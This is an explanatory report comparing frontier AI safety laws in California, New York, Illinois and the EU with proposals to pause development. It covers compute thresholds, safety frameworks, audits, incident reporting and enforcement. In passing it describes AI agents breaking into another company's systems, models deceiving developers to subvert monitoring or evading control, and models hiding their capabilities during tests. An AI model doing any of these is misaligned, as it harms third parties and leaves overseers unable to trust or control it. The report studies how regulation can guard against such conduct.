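# Technical controls, testing and security standards in national AI safety regulation, and how they compare with proposals to pause frontier development

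## What governments regulate, and with which tools

AI safety regulation consists of the laws, agreements and procedures through which governments try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Since 2023, much of it has concerned frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Such an incident might involve a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. European law also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

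Most governments have responded with tests, safeguards, security requirements and technical standards. Others believe these measures cannot keep up with the technology and that governments should slow, pause or ban frontier development.

### The tools

A technical control is a measure in or around an AI system that limits what the system can do or who can use it. Examples include filters that block requests for nerve-agent recipes, access limits, activity logs, labels on generated images and shutdown mechanisms.

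An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Testers might give a model a hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail or misbehave, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. This produces a list of failures, but a short list may only mean that the testers didn't try the methods that would have worked.

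Developers tie these together in a safety framework, a written plan stating which risks they test for, the thresholds at which they act, and what they do then. A framework might commit a company to restricting access to any model that passes a given score on virology tasks. Such plans are the common core of regulation so far. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes as of June 2026. All nine contain the same four elements: a safety framework, its publication at least in part, an assessment of risks, and measures to reduce them.

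Nearly all nine also contained security measures, which protect the model from theft and tampering. These measures mainly protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the filters that its developer placed around it. RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which grade a developer's protection by how capable an attacker it can withstand.

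A technical standard is a document in which a standards body sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as running a test or keeping records. When the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, the standard becomes a "harmonised standard", and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether the developer did what the law or its own framework requires, whereas an evaluator examines the model. Few people are available to do audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required them annually, but only from 2030, to give what the California Assembly's *SB 53* analysis called a "nascent industry" time to grow. Legislators later removed the requirement.

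The last group of tools targets development. A pause temporarily halts the training or deployment of models above a stated level, and a ban prohibits building them indefinitely. Pacing deliberately slows frontier development, usually by requiring proof of adequate safeguards before each advance.

### From a legal duty to a consequence

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on companies whose models are powerful enough to count as having systemic risk. Article 55 requires a company selling such a model in the EU to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

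The Act does not list the tests, which a harmonised standard is supposed to specify. Until that standard exists, the company can follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document of detailed measures. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the Code as a temporary tool for demonstrating compliance. If the company's red team gets the model to give useful help with a pathogen, the company must reduce that risk, perhaps with a filter and tighter access, and test again.

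If the company does too little, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 93* then allows it to request that the company take mitigation measures, limit the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it from the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

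### Where a rule can take hold

A rule can apply while a developer trains a model, while its staff use the model internally, when it releases the model, or while customers use it.

Rules on training mostly require notification. In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, but it does not need permission to continue. Because companies allocate computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate whether a model will cross the threshold before the main training run begins. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model and be able to shut it down completely. CSIS researchers did not find the shutdown requirement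 in any of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

Internal use matters because a model that is good at hacking or AI research can do damage before it is released. California's SB 53 is one of the few laws to address internal use directly. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, but the Commission treats the life of a marketed model as beginning at the start of pre-training, the long first training run that builds its general abilities.

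Most duties take effect at release. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model, and defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party for use, copying or modification. Giving the model to an outside tester does not count. Once the model is in operation, developers must report incidents. The deadline is 15 days in California, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and two to 15 days under the EU's Code of Practice, depending on the harm.

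Regulation therefore concentrates on release and what follows. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, January 2026) lists among the limitations of the EU, California and New York laws that none provides for testing before release by a body that can block the release. PauseAI UK campaigns for a pause, so it has a stake in the point, but the statutes support it. A regulator that acts after release can still withdraw a model that runs on its developer's own servers, but it cannot recall copies of the weights on other people's machines. A pause applies before or during training, when there is no finished model to test, steal or withdraw. That timing is its main attraction, but it also means that a pause stops models that would have turned out harmless.

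### Training compute as a threshold

Legislators need some way of saying which models a rule covers, and preferably one that a company can apply before it knows what its model can do. Most have chosen training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), that go into training a model. For large language models of the common "dense" design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), the Commission gives an approximation:

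C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making the prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

A model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13) has a training compute of 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that any general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has the high-impact capabilities that make it a model with systemic risk, so the full set of EU duties would apply to this one. SB 53 would not cover it, because that law applies only above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold New York also adopted. The Commission accepts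 estimates within 30% of the true figure, and an error of that size would not move this model across either threshold.

The figure is the total number of operations, regardless of how fast they are performed. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second each, running at 40% of that peak, would need about 104 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Twenty thousand would need 52 days, and the legal position would be the same. The abbreviation is confusing because "FLOPS" is also the usual name for a rate, and even CSIS expands it as operations per second. The AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines the unit as a single "mathematical operation or assignment".

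Regulators have some choice over which compute counts towards the total. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The Commission wants providers to include the compute spent on generating private synthetic data, even data they discard, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Providers may leave out testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model whose abilities they distil into a smaller one. The last exclusion leaves a gap, because a distilled model can inherit much of the larger model's ability while its provider reports only a fraction of the compute behind it.

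Some laws add a second criterion. In California, the heavier duties, including publishing a framework, fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 1047 would have used training cost instead, with a floor of $100 million for a covered model, according to the California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis. The EU also has a lower tier. It treats models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose models if they can generate language, or images or video from text, and these carry basic duties on documentation and copyright policy.

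The choice of compute threshold greatly affects how many models a rule covers. CSIS reported that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These figures are outside estimates, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use, and the true counts are probably higher.

Compute does not directly measure danger. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as those the bill covered. The compute needed for a given capability also falls over time. The Commission can partly address these problems because it can designate models that fall below the threshold and amend the threshold itself. Miller et al. point out that American states would have to pass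 a new statute.

### From the pause letter to the present

The idea of a pause predates all of these laws. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, but the laboratories continued training.

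Governments took up testing and reporting instead of a pause. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share their red-teaming results. Most state bills still use that compute threshold. Days after the order, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to test models.

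At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which have 20 signatories by CSIS's count. They promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. On paper, that was a conditional pause, though each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them.

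National governments appeared to put less emphasis on AI safety in 2025. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, his first day back in office. The third summit, held in Paris in February, was called the "AI Action Summit". Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that same month, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. US states continued to pass safety laws, with California enacting SB 53 in September and New York enacting the RAISE Act in December.

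In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. The White House considered government review of such models before release, but settled in June for a voluntary scheme. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Serious debate over slowing AI development, which had been out of favour since 2023, then resumed.

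### The positions, and what divides them

California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on disclosure. Developers write and publish their own safety plans and can be penalized for false statements about them. The EU sets binding requirements for models and can take them off the market. Engineers and officials in the standards bodies hope to turn such requirements into procedures that anyone can check. China assesses the security of public AI services before launch. The US federal government and Britain test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Advocates of pacing, a pause or a ban think these measures come too late or depend too much on tests and safeguards that do not yet work.

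These approaches differ over four questions. The first is whether tests can show that a model is safe enough. Disclosure, binding duties and voluntary testing all depend on the answer, as does pacing, which requires proof of safety before each advance. The second is whether security measures can protect a dangerous model from theft and contain the model's own actions. The third is whether companies follow the rules, and whether regulators enforce them when companies don't. The fourth, for those who would limit development, is whether anyone could verify that a laboratory or a rival state had stopped.

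## Published safety plans: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois let frontier developers design their own tests and safeguards if they publish the plan and follow it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 came first, and the other two laws copy much of it word for word.

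### The case for letting developers write the plan

The idea developed after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He then convened a working group of experts, which published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then sponsored SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch".

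The working group's formula was "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends it by starting from what the report calls an evidence dilemma. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. Much of the relevant expertise is also inside the companies. A state agency that prescribed a biology test today would know less than the people it was regulating, and the test might be obsolete before the regulation took effect.

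The state lets the companies choose their methods but requires them to show their evidence. Suppose one developer restricts access to any model that scores above a set threshold on a virology test, and a rival with a similar model doesn't. The legislature may never learn of this difference unless the companies have to disclose it. Once they do, officials can ask the rival why it doesn't restrict access, see which safeguard fails, and write a better rule in two years.

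This is a good argument in a field where the tests change every year, but it depends on someone checking what the companies disclose. Ziosi and colleagues say the approach empowers government bodies to verify industry claims, but SB 53 gives those bodies few means of doing so. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the Attorney General can sue, but no clause in the Act authorises either to inspect a developer or test a model. The working group had proposed evaluations by outside experts, as CSIS notes, but the final law leaves them optional. Ziosi and colleagues concede that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and fuller incident reports, and they call SB 53 a "critical first step". One author has since moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser to OpenAI.

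### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the statute as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a developer with no sales of its own still qualifies if a big technology company controls it.

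Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. All frontier developers must also report serious incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53.

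The Act's main requirement is that a large developer "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten topics. The developer must describe how it sets the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests for them, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover its use of outside assessors and recognised standards, internal governance, incident response, security, revisions to the framework, and the risk that a model used internally could evade oversight.

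SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but it sets no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and lists no tests. A large developer writes its own framework and can be fined for failing to follow it. Previously, no such statute penalized companies for ignoring the voluntary frameworks they published. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

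This arrangement rewards vagueness. A developer that promises to hire two outside teams before each release can break that promise, but it is hard to see how a developer could violate a commitment that *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) quotes from a published framework: "we may also solicit external expert input".

The security duty has the same structure. A large developer must describe, and then follow, its practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The Act sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could comply with defences that would stop ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service, as long as it had not promised stronger ones. The duty does not cover weights that a developer has deliberately published.

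### Incidents, fines and whistleblowers

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

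The first definition is narrow. If spies copied a model's weights and used them quietly, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under it, because nobody had been hurt. When an agent breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident seems to be reportable only if somebody is injured, the damage is catastrophic, or the model also deceived its developer in the way the fourth definition describes. Ziosi and colleagues' call for fuller incident reporting makes sense given these gaps.

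Developers must report qualifying incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, but they can give the 24-hour warning of imminent danger to the police or another suitable authority. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office will publish only anonymised annual totals, starting in 2027. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years. Much of the evidence that disclosure is meant to produce will therefore reach a few officials rather than outside researchers.

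California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whatever the company's revenue, and only the Attorney General can seek it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least €15 million, and it rises with turnover. A $1 million fine probably matters less to a developer than a public lawsuit over a false safety claim.

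SB 53 provides for no inspectors, so employees are the most likely source of information about violations and dangers. The Act protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable superior about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the complaints with officers and directors each quarter, excluding any director accused in a complaint.

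An employee who sues need only show, on the balance of the evidence, that speaking up contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. But the new protections don't cover talking to journalists, or an engineer who happens to find a problem outside their job. That engineer has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

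### What New York and Illinois change

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have required safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm and barred developers from deploying a model that created such a risk, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the original text with one modelled on California's law.

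The New York State Senate's final text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is still stricter than SB 53 in places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten topics. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one has occurred. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names its owners and contacts. The Act lists no grounds on which officials could refuse a filing, so this requirement falls short of a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

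The more important difference is that New York has a new office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, that can make rules. It can consider further reporting requirements, such as making companies submit their frameworks or supply information after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power, so tightening the rules there requires a new statute. If disclosure is meant to help officials learn and then improve the rules, New York has made improving them much easier.

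New York's legislators also removed the whistleblower protections that appeared in the first version of RAISE. CSIS calls the removal a missed opportunity, and it leaves a serious gap in a system without audits.

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, after a unanimous House vote. It repeats California's ten topics and whistleblower protections, adopts New York's 72-hour deadline and larger fines for repeat violations, and adds an annual audit by an independent third party.

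| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State body can add reporting duties | No | Yes | No |
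| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The laws apply to any developer whose models people in these states can use, so in practice they cover every major frontier company. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and said that the three states "are beginning to create a de facto national framework", as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports. On the day the Illinois House voted, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws. Anthropic also supported the bill. Their support suggests that the leading companies find these duties acceptable, which is unsurprising because the duties grew out of the companies' own practice.

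### What legislators dropped

The earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, as well as the ability to shut a model down. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds that its penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is up to $10 million and then $30 million, compared with SB 53's flat $1 million. SB 1047 would also have required operators of computing clusters to know their customers.

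The shutdown duty was among the bill's most controversial provisions. CSIS found that it had little support among the companies and other groups that legislators consulted, and that negotiators on the EU's AI Act had never considered anything like it. In his veto message, Newsom objected instead to the bill's neglect of smaller models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security". Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, leaves them out too. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. Coverage therefore can't have been the whole problem, and the two bills differed most in how much they required of developers.

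While SB 53 and RAISE were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that state legislators were turning from liability towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. In keeping with that shift, the RAISE Act lost its ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models. Hochul reasonably objected that the ban was not specific enough, since a developer would have had to guess what a court would later consider unreasonable. But without it, none of the three laws forbids the release of a dangerous model. A developer may release one if its published framework allows it, its reports are truthful and it breaks no other law.

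California and New York both came close to requiring outside audits. California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. The first version of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar requirement, which met fierce opposition and was removed before the bill was signed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights attributes that removal to months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". California has since addressed auditors separately, in SB 813 and AB 1405 of September 2026.

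The shortage of auditors, which had led California's drafters to put off their audits until 2030, became an issue in Illinois too. Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, called the audit premature, saying there were no certified auditors, settled methods or accepted safety standards. NYU Stern responds that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement will create an auditing profession. This seems right, since few firms will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy, but it doesn't guarantee that the first audits will be good.

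### Who marks the homework?

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's Code of Practice, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". This objection applies more strongly to the American state laws. Under California's SB 53, a developer chooses the tests, runs them, decides what counts as passing and reports the results.

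Supporters reply that no state agency could currently design better tests, and that what a developer publishes now has legal consequences. The developer can be fined for a misleading statement or a broken commitment, its safety staff can report it in California and Illinois, and in Illinois an auditor will review its records. These measures deal fairly well with a company that lies, but badly with one that sets itself an easy test, passes it and reports the result honestly, because that company has complied with all three laws.

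From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an auditor once a year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and is entitled to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read that material on the developer's premises and may forbid note-taking.

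A framework might state that the company will run named virology tests before each release and restrict access if the model scores above 60%. The auditor can find out whether staff ran the tests, what the model scored, whether a senior person with real authority signed off, and whether the company restricted access when it should have. If the company released a model that scored 65% without restrictions, the auditor's report must describe the deviation and the company's explanation for it.

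Under the Act, the auditor must give an opinion on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties on frameworks and transparency, and must assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether 60% was a sensible threshold, whether the tests would catch a model that could help make a pathogen, or whether the restrictions would stop a determined user. The audit also doesn't have to cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections of the Act, except where the framework includes commitments on them.

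For the same reason, clean audits are of little use for comparing companies. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* argues that audits without a trusted evaluation framework will be inconsistent and even meaningless. "Meaningless" is too strong, since an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without an agreed theory of AI safety. But two developers with very different safeguards could both pass, and a customer or legislator who read only the verdicts couldn't tell them apart.

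The state won't necessarily see the full findings either. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The Act also allows redactions when officials ask for access to the report. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some, but no clause obliges a developer to hand one over.

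NYU Stern considers the audit a real but modest form of accountability, and wants the Illinois agency to issue guidance on what an adequate audit involves. It also urges other states to set substantive standards for the frameworks themselves. An auditor could then report that a company had followed its framework but that the framework was too weak. The Illinois Act doesn't require auditors to report on whether a framework is strong enough.

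## Binding duties and removal from the market: the EU, South Korea and Australia

An Illinois auditor can confirm that a company followed its safety framework, but no one is required to judge whether the framework is adequate. The EU regulator can make that judgment. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce that risk, whatever they promised in their frameworks, and a provider that does too little may have to change its model or take it off the market. South Korea has enacted a milder law of this kind, and Australia plans one.

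### Why make safety a legal duty?

The European Commission bases its case on how widely companies reuse these models. A hospital's booking assistant, a bank's fraud software and a school's tutoring app may all run on the same model, so a fault in it can affect products whose makers can't repair it. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Commission concentrates on the most advanced providers for this reason. The press release that ASIS quotes lists "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" and loss of control over a model as examples of systemic risk. Most victims of either would never have bought anything from the provider, so regulators can't rely on customers to punish careless companies.

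The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) invokes the precautionary principle for risks where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". California's working group faced the same shortage of evidence and proposed to gather more through disclosure, while the Code calls for providers to act on the risk in the meantime. Providers should use at least state-of-the-art methods unless they can show that a simpler one conclusively rules the risk out.

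The drafters admit that finding the best methods "remains an evolving challenge", so they prescribe a process and an aim and leave much of the method to the company. Developers write their own frameworks in both the EU and California. The main difference is that a European regulator can reject the framework.

### Which models the EU covers

A model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider has to argue from the model's capabilities. A provider might succeed if its model is much less capable than the size of the training run would suggest.

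The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts who advise on these models, according to the European Commission's text of Article 51. The criteria, in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. The law presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission can therefore designate distilled models that the threshold misses. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model that qualifies, the Commission can designate the model anyway under Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

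Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the duties apply wherever the provider is based, as long as it places the model on the EU market. Publishing the weights does not exempt a provider from the heavier duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The rules became enforceable in 2026 for new models and will become enforceable in 2027 for existing ones, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* notes. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that delayed other parts of the Act, did not postpone these duties.

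### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55 imposes four duties on the provider. The first is to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing. The second, as quoted on the website RGPD, is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks from the model's development, sale and use. The third is to record serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay. The fourth is to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

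A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Samwald and colleagues state in the Code's objectives that adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could find that a signatory had broken the law.

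### One model, from training run to release

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. An invented example shows what the chapter involves.

If a company calculates on 1 March that its next training run will use 3 × 10^25 operations, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it notifies the Commission on 15 March, it must confirm its framework by 12 April and at least two weeks before release. Within five business days of confirming the framework, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

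The framework must define risk tiers, which are levels of capability at which a particular danger becomes more serious, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. For biological weapons, the company might set its first tier at a model that repeats textbook biology, its second at one that could help a biology graduate fix a failed laboratory procedure, and its third at one that could guide a beginner through the whole process. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's present abilities.

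The company must also estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. SB 53's ten topics include no such forecast. The forecast gives officials some warning, although a company with a product to launch has reasons to overestimate how much time remains. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, drew mainly on the Code to write its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows what a complete document might look like for a hypothetical developer.

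During training, the company runs quick automated tests at trigger points it chooses, such as each time the compute used so far doubles. If the results are worrying, it must look more closely. Before release, it must carry out a full assessment. The Code names four risks that every provider must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other systemic risks, write scenarios for each one, collect outside evidence such as incident records, and test the model.

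The Code requires evaluators to try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, and to allow for the possibility that a model hides what it can do. They must also have enough time, for example 20 business days, and access to versions of the model with few safeguards.

In the example, the model can fix 43% of the failed laboratory procedures in a test. The company's biologists think that a model becomes seriously useful to an attacker at about 50%. The Code requires a safety margin, because tests miss some capabilities and users find better ways to use a model after its release. The company therefore set its second tier at 40%, and the model has reached it.

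The company adds the safeguards it planned for that tier: a filter on dangerous biology requests, further training to refuse them, and identity checks for customers who need the full model. It must test whether these measures withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Independent external evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions under the Code. A company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the full process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. Here the external evaluators get past the filter in four of 50 attempts, so the company repairs it and repeats the assessment, reusing any earlier work that still applies.

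It also needs a security goal specifying the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. Companies' defences could differ greatly depending on whether they include foreign intelligence services, a difference that RAND's security levels grade. The security commitment doesn't apply if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

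The company then sends the AI Office a Model Report containing the test results, the external evaluators' reports, a description of the safeguards, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The company must also state when those reasons would stop holding, for instance if somebody published a reliable way around the biology filter. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version first.

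The company decides whether to release the model and does not need the AI Office's approval first. Under the Code it may proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, and this condition covers further development and internal use as well as sales. If the risks aren't acceptable, it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. On paper this is a conditional pause like the one in the Seoul commitments, except that a regulator reads the company's reasoning.

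After release, the developer must keep monitoring the model and updating the report, and it must review the framework at least every 12 months. It must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within 15. The five-day deadline covers the theft of model weights and, unlike California's rule, applies even if the theft has hurt nobody.

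### If the Commission disagrees

Suppose researchers find a new way around the biology filter three months after release, and the company insists the risk is still acceptable. The Commission can first request documents. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the AI Office to test the model after consulting the Board, on which the member states sit. The Office may investigate a systemic risk directly, but to check only compliance, it must first find the documents insufficient. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API (the interface through which programs use the model) or by other means.

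This power is the largest difference between the EU system and the American state laws. The AI Office can run a harder test instead of accepting the company's figure of 43%.

If the test confirms the problem, the Commission can request mitigation measures. Under Article 93, as published by the European Commission, it can do so only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", and the article does not require such a finding for that request. The Commission and the provider may hold a "structured dialogue" first. If the provider offers, for example, to fix the filter within a month and suspend biology features until then, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case. Most disputes will probably end this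 way, since a negotiated repair is quicker than a contested withdrawal and less disruptive for businesses that use the model.

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" these measures, and a provider that refuses can be fined. *Article 101* allows fines for providers that intentionally or negligently do any of four things: break the Act's rules, fail to supply documents or supply misleading ones, ignore a measure requested under Article 93, or refuse access for an evaluation. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine of 3% is €600 million. The alternative maximum of €15 million applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

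A very rich company could in theory ignore a withdrawal request, pay the fine and keep selling. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would make continued defiance more expensive, but sets no rate for them. Under the same article, the company has a right to be heard before the Commission decides, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A determined provider could therefore delay the outcome for a long time, while a dangerous model might stay on the market.

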